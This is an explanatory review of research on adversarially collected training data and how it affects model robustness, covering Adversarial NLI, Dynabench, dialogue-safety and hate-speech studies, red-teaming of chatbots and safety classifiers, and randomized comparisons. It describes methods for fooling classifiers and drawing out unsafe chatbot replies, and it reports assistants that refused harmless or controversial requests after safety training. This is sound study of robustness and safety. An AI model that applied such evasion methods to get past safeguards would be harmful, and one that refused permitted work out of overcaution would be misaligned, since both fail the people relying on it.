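# Do adversarially collected datasets make models more robust and general?

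## What is adversarially collected data, and why might it help?

In adversarial data collection, people write examples of a task to try to fool a language model. They see the model's answer to each example and earn a reward when it gets a valid one wrong. Researchers then use the examples to train or test models. In ordinary data collection, also called standard or non-adversarial, people write examples without trying to fool a model. Most controlled comparisons of the two methods date from 2019 to 2022 and used models that are small by 2026 standards.

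### Shortcuts in crowdsourced datasets

In the 2010s, researchers began paying large numbers of online workers to write examples for language tasks. Models trained on those examples soon scored well on test examples from the same source, but much of their score turned out to come from shortcuts.

In natural language inference, for example, a model reads a text, the premise, and a second sentence, the hypothesis. It then decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The instructions for SNLI, a large inference dataset, used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise supports the claim that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch, and leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick.

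SNLI's workers had to write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, and they often used the same methods. They used "nobody" or "never" to contradict a premise, added a purpose to leave things open, and replaced a specific word with a general one to write a supported hypothesis, as the instructions had done in changing "dogs" to "animals". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It picked the right label for 67% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Such a classifier is called a hypothesis-only model, and the patterns it picks up are called annotation artifacts. The best of three models that used both the premise and the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest.

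Extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a given passage, had a similar problem. Workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs for *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the best-known dataset of this kind. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity. The question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is the word "gravity".

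Papers in this literature often report two scores, exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 measures word overlap and equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that the model marked. If the reference is "New York" and the model marks "New York City", exact match is 0, but P is 2/3, R is 1, and F1 is 80%. When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the dataset's score is the average over questions. F1 is more lenient, which is useful because two people's answers can differ by an inessential phrase. That is the main reason people tested on SQuAD scored 86.8% F1 but only 77.0% exact match.

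Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one distracting sentence to the end of SQuAD passages without changing the right answer. One question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage names John Elway. A model answered correctly at first, but switched to Jeff Dean after a sentence was added about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. People lost 13 points on the same test, but only about 3 on a version that did not select the most damaging of several distractors. The models had apparently learned to look for a sentence that shares words with the question, which usually works on SQuAD.

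### How a collection session works

Jia and Liang built their distractors from rules and had workers clean them up. In adversarial collection the workers look for the failures themselves. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, ran a version for question answering that later studies borrowed from. The adversary model, meaning the model that workers try to fool, was one of three trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, an older neural network, or the stronger pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. A session goes like this:

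1. The worker gets a Wikipedia passage.
2. The worker writes a question about it and highlights the shortest span that answers it.
3. The adversary model reads the passage and the question and marks its own answer.
4. The software computes F1 between the two answers. Above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries another question. Otherwise the worker wins and the question is a candidate for the dataset.
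5. Three other people try to answer the question. If none of them gives a matching answer, the question drops out.

The 40% rule keeps a model's answer of "New York City" from counting as a failure when the worker marked "New York". But if a model marks six words and the worker marked only one of them, the model's answer scores 29% and counts as a failure, even if a reader would have accepted it. Bartolo and colleagues applied the last step only to validation and test questions. For the training questions, they relied on screening workers and reviewing samples of their output.

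Pay varies between studies. Bartolo and colleagues paid $2.00 for a task of up to five questions that beat the model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) kept the 40% threshold but paid $0.75 for any five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model. A worker who fooled it every time earned $1.50, twice the base pay.

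For natural language inference, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gave each worker a passage and a target label. The worker wrote a hypothesis to fit that label, saw the model's probability for each label, and had up to five tries to fool the model in the first round and ten in later rounds. In one news item, a goose ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it neutral.

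The check by other people matters because a writer's mistake looks exactly like a fooled model. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, and other people confirmed a model error on 18.3%. In the second round, against a stronger model, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so about half of the apparent successes were not confirmed. Wrong or disputable answers that stay in a dataset are called label noise. Adversarial collection is especially prone to it because, as the model improves, a larger share of its apparent errors are likely to be human mistakes.

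Studies also differ in which examples they keep. Bartolo and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got wrong. Nie and colleagues built their test sets the same way, so the first round's model necessarily scores zero on that round's test set. But their training set also included the examples that the model got right, which made up more than four in five of all those collected. "Adversarially collected" training data can therefore consist mostly of examples that the model got right.

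### Static, dynamic and filtered

A round is one cycle of collecting data and, in some studies, retraining the adversary model on it. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes static from dynamic collection. In static collection, the adversary model stays the same. In dynamic collection, researchers retrain it after every round on all the data collected so far, and workers then try to fool the new version. A worker who finds a trick that fools a static model can keep using it, but retraining should fix that weakness and force the worker to find a new trick.

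Adversarial filtering sounds similar, but people don't write new examples. Instead, researchers take an existing pool and remove the examples that are easy for a model. Bartolo and colleagues distinguish this from live collection because a writer who sees the model's answers can probe it and adjust the next question, while filtering can only select from existing questions. Researchers have since automated the writing too. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a large language model writes a hypothesis for a given premise and target label.

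### From contests to Dynabench

The idea has a precedent in computer security, where some teams in "build it, break it, fix it" contests try to write secure programs and others look for flaws. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) adapted the contest to language. Builders made systems that, for example, judge whether a film review is positive. Breakers looked at the systems' output on sample data and then wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" A pair broke a system only if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, because such a pair shows where the system's ability ends. Breakers could not test their sentences on a live model as they wrote, and the contest had no fixing stage.

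Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) restored the fixing step in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. Their crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. The team then retrained the classifier on the results and repeated the process. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. Nie and colleagues drew on both projects and applied the procedure to natural language inference.

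In September 2020 Facebook turned the method into a shared web platform, Dynabench, with four initial tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) explains that each task runs in rounds against one or more of the best current models. The main measure is the share of all written examples that cause a model error confirmed by other people. Meta AI's launch post, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), compares static benchmarks to written exams, which students can cram for, and dynamic ones to oral exams, where the examiner can ask follow-up questions. A year later outside researchers could set up their own tasks, and Facebook AI (2021) counted 400,000 raw examples. The count had passed 500,000 by the time MLCommons, an engineering consortium, formed a working group to develop the platform. The group's page, MLCommons'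 *Data-centric ML*, gives its key scientific question as whether dynamic collection leads to faster progress than static collection, so the group itself treats the matter as open.

### Three meanings of "more robust"

In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) define robustness in general terms as the accuracy of a model trained on examples from one distribution, D, when it is tested on examples from a different one, D′. A model's robustness therefore depends on the choice of D′, which may contain inputs that somebody altered to make a model fail, or inputs that differ naturally, for example because they come from another subject area or dialect. Wang and colleagues note that researchers know rather little about whether gains on one kind of input carry over to the other, and that in image recognition they may hardly carry over at all.

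Claims about adversarially collected data come in three versions, and the same study can support one and undercut another.

Training on adversarially collected data may help a model do better on other adversarial tests, made of examples that people wrote to fool the same adversary model or a different one. If the training helps at all, it should help here, because the test resembles the training data. For some uses, doing well on such examples is the real goal. For example, trolls will probe an offensive-language classifier much as Dinan and colleagues' workers did.

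A model trained on adversarially collected data may do no worse on ordinary tests of the same task, such as SQuAD's own questions. This is more a requirement than a benefit, since few people want a system that answers trick questions well but plain ones badly.

Or a model may do better on out-of-domain tests, whose texts or questions come from a different source than the training data. For example, a model trained on questions about Wikipedia articles might have to answer questions about biomedical papers or school textbooks. This is the most ambitious claim, and probably what most readers think "robust" means.

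Some tests fit more than one category. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues used DROP, a reading test heavy on counting and arithmetic, as one of their outside tests. But DROP had been collected with BiDAF as the adversary model, and BiDAF was also one of the three adversaries in *Beat the AI*. A gain on DROP could therefore reflect general skill or training on questions written to fool the same model.

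### The case for and the case against

If a model gets a valid question wrong, its training data probably lacked something needed to answer it. Collecting more data in the ordinary way may not supply what is missing, because workers repeat themselves and the model already handles most of what they write. Ettinger and colleagues point out that standard training also pushes models to neglect whatever is rare. Negation is uncommon enough that ignoring it barely affects a model's average performance, but someone paid to fool the model will target it. Adversarial collection should also discourage the habits that produce artifacts. Meta AI gives the example of a model that answers "2" to every "how many" question. Workers would fool it easily, but once their examples went into the training data, they would have to look for another weakness. Wallace and colleagues describe the ideal end state as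 data that covers most of what the task involves. Kiela and colleagues make the more modest argument that a responsive partner gives writers more reason to write good examples.

However, a model's failures may reflect the model more than the data. Workers may target one model's quirks and write many odd questions of a narrow kind, so that the data becomes less varied and no longer resembles the task. Kiela and colleagues call unnatural data "a real risk" and admit that future models can't be put in the loop. They suggest using several different models as adversaries at once, keeping the tests from every earlier round, and mixing in ordinary data. They also concede that adversarial data is expensive to collect. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, against $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for its successor, MultiNLI. The same money would buy one and a half to two times as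 many ordinary examples, but studies that compare datasets of equal size don't account for this advantage.

The disagreement is about how much adversarial examples overlap with the inputs a model will meet in a new setting. Kaushik and colleagues note that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee robustness to a change of distribution. The usual assumption is that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input does not. Adversarial examples should then help most where they cover inputs that the model handles badly and that also occur in the new setting. But workers earn their bonus for any valid question the model gets wrong, even if nobody is likely to ask it.

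## Where has training on adversarially collected data helped?

Training on adversarially collected data has most clearly improved performance on adversarial tests, both in natural language inference and in tasks where hostile users attack the system. On ordinary tests, the effects range from no change to a moderate loss. There is less evidence from out-of-domain tests, and it is mixed.

### Adversarial NLI

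Nie and colleagues collected 162,865 training examples in three rounds. In the first, workers wrote hypotheses about short Wikipedia passages to fool a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the second, they tried to fool one of several RoBERTa models, picked at random each turn so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. These models had also trained on the first round's examples and on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. For the third round, the team added the second round's examples to the training data and also gave workers passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles.

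The model became harder to fool. The confirmed error rate fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. In the third, it was 8.6% overall and 6.9% on Wikipedia passages. Most of the fall came between the first two rounds, when the team both added data and switched from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa. Between the second and third rounds, the type of model stayed the same, and the rate on Wikipedia passages fell by only about one point.

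Nie and colleagues tested the data itself by training RoBERTa on two sets of equal size. The first combined SNLI and MNLI, about 943,000 examples. The second replaced about 163,000 of those examples with the adversarial ones. The table gives percent accuracy on each round's development set (examples held back for comparing models) and on the two ordinary datasets. MNLI has two development sets, one from the same genres as its training data and one from other genres.

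| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI, same genres | MNLI, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Same size, part replaced by adversarial data | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 | 90.7 |

The gains are large, but on the last two rounds part of the improvement only brought RoBERTa back up to chance. The development sets for those rounds contain only examples that fooled other RoBERTa models, and RoBERTa started below the roughly 33% that guessing would score. It ended only 7 to 9 points above chance, and on the corresponding test sets a model that was never given the passage did almost as well as one that was.

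Scores on the ordinary datasets changed by at most 0.1 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial data is more efficient per example. This slightly overstates the results on the ordinary tests, because a model trained on 943,000 examples may lose a sixth of them without much harm, whatever replaces them. In a second comparison with smaller training sets, accuracy fell by 0.2 points on SNLI, rose by 0.5 on the genres in MNLI's training set and fell by 0.1 on its other genres. The paper also reports then-record scores, including 92.9% on SNLI, but RoBERTa trained without adversarial examples had already reached 92.6%, above the previous record of 91.6%.

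Training on the adversarial examples alone is a harder test of how well they generalize. RoBERTa trained this way scored 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on the MNLI genres that appear in MNLI's training data, compared with 92.6% and 90.8% when it trained on SNLI and MNLI themselves. So the model learned most of the ordinary task from a dataset about one sixth the size, with different passages. The experiment lacks a third model trained on 163,000 ordinary examples about the same passages as the adversarial ones.

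The choice of adversarial examples also matters. Nie and colleagues compared equal numbers of confirmed model errors and unverified examples, which include those the model got right, and found the confirmed errors much more useful. In the later rounds, models trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance. Most of the training set consists of examples that didn't fool the model, so a fairly small part of it probably produced much of the benefit.

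The team then turned to stress tests, each of which targets one known weakness. They compared RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER with RoBERTa trained on the same data plus Adversarial NLI:

- Accuracy on numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%.
- On antonyms it rose from 81.6% to 85.9%, and from 77.2% to 82.1% on a second version of the test.
- On word overlap it fell slightly, from 67.9% to 67.4% and from 66.2% to 65.6%.
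- On negation it stayed at about 62%.
- On the SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, it went from 84.5% to 84.7%.

The big gain in this comparison is in numerical reasoning, and workers had written many hypotheses about numbers and dates. Nie and colleagues name negation and word overlap among the tests where their data seems particularly useful, but the comparison doesn't support that. This suggests that adversarial training fixes the weaknesses its writers target and doesn't fix others. The second model also had 163,000 more training examples, so the stress tests, unlike the table above, don't hold the amount of data constant.

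Even the equal-size comparison can't isolate the effect of the adversary model, because too much else changed. SNLI's premises are short photo captions, while Adversarial NLI's are passages of several sentences. The writers were also different people, and they earned a bonus for each confirmed model error. A model might therefore do better on the new development sets because it had trained on passages of the same length, from the same sources, with hypotheses by the same workers. Nie and colleagues tested whether the shared workers mattered by keeping some workers' examples out of the training data. On those workers' test examples, the RoBERTa model trained on all the training data scored 49.7%, compared with 53.7% on the whole test set. Familiarity with particular writers therefore explains little of the gain, but the passages remain a possible cause. Kaushik and colleagues later addressed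 the problem by randomly assigning writers to adversarial or standard data collection. Nobody seems to have repeated the Adversarial NLI comparison with the far larger models of 2025 and 2026.

### Offensive messages

Dinan and colleagues came closer to isolating the adversary model's effect. They collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had to get past a classifier, and another 3,000 from workers who only had to write something offensive. The instructions were otherwise the same, and both groups were told to count a message as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. The team added nine harmless chat messages for every offensive one, then trained a BERT classifier on each set together with Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a large collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

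The table gives F1 for the offensive class. The formula is the same as for question answering, but P (precision) is now the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and R (recall) is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

| Test | Wikipedia comments only | Plus ordinary data | Plus adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
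| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The first classifier scores zero by design, since every adversarial message had to fool it. Of the 300 offensive messages in the adversarial tests, the classifier trained on adversarial data caught 195 and the one trained on ordinary data caught 86. The two were fairly close in the first round, so much of the improvement there came from having more offensive chat messages to learn from. The gap widened in later rounds, when messages also had to fool a classifier already trained on adversarial examples.

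Differences between the two sets of messages help to explain this. In a sample of 100 from each, 13% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, but none of the adversarial ones did. Negation and figurative language were nearly twice as common in the adversarial sample. A classifier can detect a swear word without using the rest of the sentence, so training on the ordinary data did less to make it learn anything else.

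The protection was weaker when workers wrote replies in a conversation instead of standalone messages. In the third round, workers scored an average of 1.6 out of 5 at getting standalone messages past the classifiers. When Dinan and colleagues asked workers to continue a conversation and get their replies past the final, most hardened classifier, the average went back up to 2.89. A reply can be hurtful because of what came before it, even if its own words are harmless, and the classifier hadn't been trained on conversations. The team collected 3,000 of these replies, and the best classifier trained on them reached an F1 of 66.4 when it was given the preceding conversation and 59.0 when it wasn't.

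After adversarial training, the classifier's flags were also wrong more often. On Wikipedia comments, precision fell from 85.3% for the original classifier to 71.4% for the adversarially trained one, so the share of mistaken flags nearly doubled, from 15% to 29%. With ordinary data in place of adversarial data, it was 18%. This is probably because workers earned points only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, not for harmless ones it wrongly flagged, so the new examples mostly taught it to flag more. The cut-off for flagging may also have contributed, since the team tuned it on adversarial examples for one classifier and on ordinary ones for the other.

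### Hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), twenty trained annotators wrote hateful text that a classifier might miss and harmless text that it might wrongly flag. The first classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on eleven public datasets with about 469,000 entries. Over four rounds, the annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

From the second round on, half of the entries were copies of existing entries, changed just enough to reverse the label, for example by replacing a minority group with the local council as the target of a complaint. The annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers. In the second round, some annotators reused one sentence pattern with different groups filled in, partly to exploit a weakness they had found. The team banned these patterns because they made the data too easy to learn from. For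 the last two rounds, the annotators also looked at real hateful posts for inspiration.

The share of entries that fooled the current model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The first drop may be partly due to the edited copies, whose writers weren't working against a live model. But the annotators were also getting better, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

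Vidgen and colleagues also tested their models on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short entries that covers 29 functions, such as telling hateful phrases from harmless ones that look similar. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. The last model was right on 95% of the hateful entries and 93% of the harmless ones, compared with 91% and 67% for the second model, so further collection removed many false alarms without causing the model to miss more hate. Perspective, a widely used commercial classifier, scored 77% overall and only 48% on harmless entries.

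HateCheck is not a fully independent test of this result, because in the second round the team gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to target, and HateCheck tests similar ones. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and found 21 entries that matched HateCheck's except for capitalization and punctuation. They also note that a good HateCheck score shows that a model lacks particular weaknesses, not that it can recognize hate in general.

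The study has no ordinary dataset of equal size for comparison, but its results for each round give some idea of what helped. A model trained only on first-round entries had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes) of 52.4 on the fourth round's test. The starting model, trained only on older public datasets, scored 60.9, and a model trained only on second-round entries scored 74.9. Entries in both rounds were adversarial, but the second round added the edited copies and the list of weaknesses. Writing against a model doesn't seem to have been enough without them. The comparison is rough, though, because the fourth round's test also contains edited copies, which favors models trained on such pairs.

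Two studies from 2025 have since tested these models on other material. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested the classifiers from all four rounds on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The first round's model had an average macro F1 of 59.8 across the years, while the later ones, trained on more adversarial examples, scored 55.3, 56.4 and 59.2. A second experiment replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word of the same meaning. The first model changed its answer in 3.5% of cases and the later ones in 5.0% to 6.5%. These differences are small, but there is no sign that more adversarial training prepared the models for new language. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, scored 70.8 on the Reddit posts.

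The other study, *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), compared eight detectors on 7,838 texts that language models had written. The detector trained on Vidgen and colleagues' data came third, with an F1 of 82.5. A detector with the same underlying architecture, trained on collections of tweets, came first with 86.4. The adversarial data therefore carried over reasonably well to an unfamiliar kind of text, but had no visible advantage over ordinary data. The training sets differed in many ways, so the result doesn't show that tweets are better training data. According to *PersonaHate* (2026), hate speech detectors still commonly do well on one dataset and poorly on others.

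### Conversations with a chatbot

Dinan and colleagues' workers had attacked only classifiers of human messages, but a classifier for a chatbot has to judge what the bot is about to say. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, therefore asked workers to lead chatbots into unsafe replies. Each conversation ran to 14 turns. The worker labeled each of the bot's replies as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The dataset has 5,784 conversations with nearly 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of the offensive ones came from the bots.

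Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on these conversations and the older data, including Dinan and colleagues' messages. Its F1 on held-out adversarial conversations was 80.8, compared with 60.7 for a classifier of the same size trained without the new data, but it scored 1.5 to 2 points lower on the three older tests. A version given only the latest message in each conversation still scored 78.3 on the adversarial conversations, so most of the gain didn't depend on the earlier messages.

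They then placed the classifier between the chatbot and the user. If it flagged something, the bot changed the subject. Human judges rated the bot's replies in 180 adversarial conversations:

| System | Safe replies on the adversarial test | Changes of subject in normal chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 55.0% | none |
| With Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| With Xu and colleagues' classifier, older data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
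| With the new adversarial conversations added | 94.4% | 0.3% |

Here the adversarial data came with fewer false alarms. Judges who compared conversations with the protected and unprotected bots preferred the protected one 47% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. False alarms probably fell because the new training data contained about 42,000 safe messages alongside 27,000 offensive ones, all from the same conversations. The classifier could therefore learn what a harmless message looks like even in a hostile exchange. Dinan and colleagues had taken all their harmless examples from friendly chat.

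A weakness of the safety figure is that nobody was probing the new system itself for flaws. Workers had written the 180 conversations against a range of earlier bots, and the judges saw only the new system's reply at a fixed point in each one. Xu and colleagues' analysis suggests this matters, because workers became better at drawing out unsafe replies later in a conversation, apparently as they learned what a particular bot was vulnerable to.

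### Red-team data and new kinds of misuse

Companies now do something similar called red-teaming, where people attack a system to find its failures before others do. The records can also be used as training data. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), participants held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and chose between two of its replies at a time. Anthropic used their choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmful a reply is, and then used that model to build safer assistants.

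Adversarially collected data can cover only what its writers think of. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a classifier meant to catch story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. The contractors looking for its failures mostly found ones with indirect injuries. After about an hour with the team's own tool, one of the researchers found a far worse failure, in which a character plainly dies. Microsoft's red team similarly notes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that safety datasets measure known kinds of harm, while a model with new abilities, such as greater persuasiveness, may cause harms that nobody has yet defined.

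No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained models on human red-team data and on an equal amount of ordinary safety data, then compared them on unseen kinds of misuse, so the recent evidence is indirect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available safety classifiers on prompts from published collections and on 145 new ones. The classifier with the best overall accuracy, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts, but one of IBM's classifiers had the smallest drop, at only 6.5 points.

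Young suspects that some of the classifiers had trained on the published prompts. That would explain the large drop, but the new prompts may also be harder, and a sample of 145 leaves a margin of error of about 8 points. The classifiers' makers also used different mixtures of human and synthetic data. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about high scores on familiar attacks, but it doesn't show whether human red-team data generalizes better or worse than other data. A small drop doesn't prove that a classifier is good, since the IBM model sometimes produced harmful content instead of blocking the request.

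How well the training data covers each kind of harm seems to matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, after standard training, chat models gave harmful replies to 29.7% of test prompts in rare categories of harm (those that each made up less than 5% of the training data) and to 16.5% in more common ones. Training in stages cut these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, though the models remained weaker on the rare categories. Human red-teamers may not have written the prompts, so these results tell us more about coverage than about who writes the prompts.

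There is some evidence that training against one kind of attack helps against others. In *CHASE* (2026), a model trained against machine-written attacks also became more resistant to other types of attack, and more so than with training against a fixed set of attack templates. Developers increasingly train against machine-written attacks. For the safety classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic had a language model write additional attacks for the training data.

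### When users really are adversaries

One could reply that transfer to ordinary tests is irrelevant for these systems. People do try to get hateful posts past moderation, as Vidgen and colleagues point out, and a classifier that misses those posts isn't doing its job. On this view, catching 195 messages instead of 86 matters far more than doing slightly worse on Wikipedia comments.

The argument holds only if real attackers behave like the people who wrote the training data. Workers who had trouble fooling Dinan and colleagues' classifier with single messages found it easier again once they could reply to a conversation, and real attackers can make that kind of change at any time. The gain will last longer if developers keep collecting new attacks rather than collecting them only once.

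The other assumption is that the protection doesn't make the system too much worse for harmless users. Even a system under constant attack serves many of them. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about one in ten chatbot conversations may contain unprovoked abuse, and much of that abuse is probably obvious enough for an ordinary classifier to catch.

In Dinan and colleagues' experiments, the classifier trained on adversarial data raised about 17 more false alarms per thousand harmless Wikipedia comments than the one trained on ordinary data, but it caught about 36 more of every hundred disguised offensive messages. By a rough calculation from these figures, the extra catches equal the extra false alarms when there is about one disguised offensive message for every twenty harmless ones. If disguised messages are rarer, switching to the adversarial classifier adds more mistakes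 than it removes, ignoring a small gain on openly offensive comments. This assumes that a false alarm is as bad as a miss. A site where moderators review every flagged message could tolerate many more false alarms than a chatbot that refuses to answer flagged messages, because the moderators can correct them.

Training on red-team prompts made some of Anthropic's early chat assistants much less helpful. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a model can score very well on these prompts just by saying that it can't answer. This only requires recognizing harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be useful. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger proportion of ordinary requests for help. *Constitutional AI* (2022) adds that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.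 The assistant often refused controversial questions, and it could get stuck giving evasive answers after one objectionable request. Because the evasiveness came partly from what crowdworkers rewarded, collecting more attacks of the same kind would not have fixed it.

Newer work still finds the trade-off. The model in *CHASE* that resisted several types of attack also refused harmless requests whose form resembled the attacks. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found a related pattern in reward models, which score replies during a chat model's training. Reward models trained for harmlessness did better on adversarial tests, where a reply may look helpful but be misleading, while those trained for helpfulness did better on standard tests of helpfulness.

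Adding adversarial conversations to the training data made Xu and colleagues' chatbot safer, and it also interrupted normal chat less often, so safety gains don't always disrupt normal use. A developer can find out whether they do only by measuring both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's safety classifiers by the number of serious vulnerabilities that human red-teamers found per thousand attempts. It also measured how often the classifiers refused requests from real users in the first week after deployment.

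## What happens when writers are assigned at random to adversarial or ordinary collection?

Randomly assigning writers to adversarial or ordinary collection can separate the effect of the adversary model from that of different writers and longer passages, which the Adversarial NLI comparison could not do. Two teams have tried this, both for extractive question answering, and both found that training on adversarial data helps on adversarial tests. Their out-of-domain results conflict, with ordinary data usually giving better results in the first experiment and adversarial data giving better results in the second.

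### Three groups of writers, one set of passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2021. They randomly assigned 741 writers to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA (a newer pretrained model) or write questions without a model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and earned the same base pay, but only the first two could earn a bonus for fooling a model. Both models had already been trained on about 23,000 questions from a version of Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches.

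The team then built training sets that were matched passage by passage. If the writers had fooled BERT with three questions about a passage, for example, those three went into one set. A second set got three questions drawn at random from all the questions the same group had written about that passage, whether or not the questions had fooled BERT. A third set got three from the ordinary writers. The team did the same for ELECTRA, and the resulting sets had roughly 11,000 to 15,000 questions each.

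This rules out most other explanations for a difference between the trained models. Because writers were assigned at random, neither kind of data should come from better writers on average. The sets are equally large and cover the same passages in the same proportions, so a topic on which BERT was easy to fool has the same weight in all three. The remaining difference is the adversarial task, which combines special instructions, a view of the model's answers and the chance of a bonus. The experiment measures only their combined effect.

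Only the random draw gets the full benefit of random assignment. The fooling questions were selected further, and that selection depends partly on who wrote them, since some writers are better at fooling a model than others and some are more careless. Matching by passage doesn't correct for that. The random draw therefore shows what happens when people try to fool a model, while the fooling questions also reflect the researchers' choice to keep only the successes.

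### Better on adversarial tests, worse on most others

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on these sets. They first tested the models on the questions from *Beat the AI*, all of which an earlier model had answered incorrectly. RoBERTa did much better after training on adversarial questions than after training on ordinary ones. Its exact match was 21.9% rather than 12.8% in one comparison, and 30.2% rather than 20.0% in another. No writer in this study had worked against RoBERTa, so the benefit isn't limited to the model that the writers faced. Even after training on adversarial questions, RoBERTa failed to match the reference answer on more than two thirds of the test questions.

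The out-of-domain tests were the 12 datasets of MRQA, a collection for measuring how well reading models generalize. It includes trivia, school exams and questions by biomedical experts. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 when trained on ordinary data. On BioASQ, the biomedical dataset, its exact-match score was 35.1% after training on ordinary data and 23.5% after training on adversarial data. Luck could easily produce one significant difference in 12 tests, but not nine in the same direction.

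For RoBERTa, the exception was DROP, where training on adversarial data worked better. DROP is itself adversarial and requires a lot of arithmetic, and the adversarial writers in the new study asked more questions with numerical answers than the ordinary writers did. DROP therefore resembles the adversarial training data more than the other 11 datasets do, so the exception fits the general pattern that models do better on questions like those they were trained on.

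Ordinary training data has an advantage on several of the MRQA datasets, because crowdworkers wrote those without a model to fool too. This could make the out-of-domain tests unfair, but it can't explain the result on BioASQ, where experts wrote the questions and BERT still lost almost 12 points. Most questions that people ask a system are also not attempts to trick it, so a test without trick questions is a reasonable stand-in for normal use.

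The differences shrank when the team added the new questions to the adversary models' original training data instead of training on them alone. This is partly because the original 23,000 questions, which are the same in every condition, make up about two thirds of the combined set. Few developers would throw away the data they already have, so they would probably see smaller gains on adversarial tests, and smaller losses elsewhere, than the results for the new data alone suggest.

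### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

The most surprising result is that a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions generally trained better models than the questions that had fooled the adversary. If adversarial data is useful because it exposes a model's errors, the random sample should have trained worse models, since it contains fewer questions that fooled the adversary.

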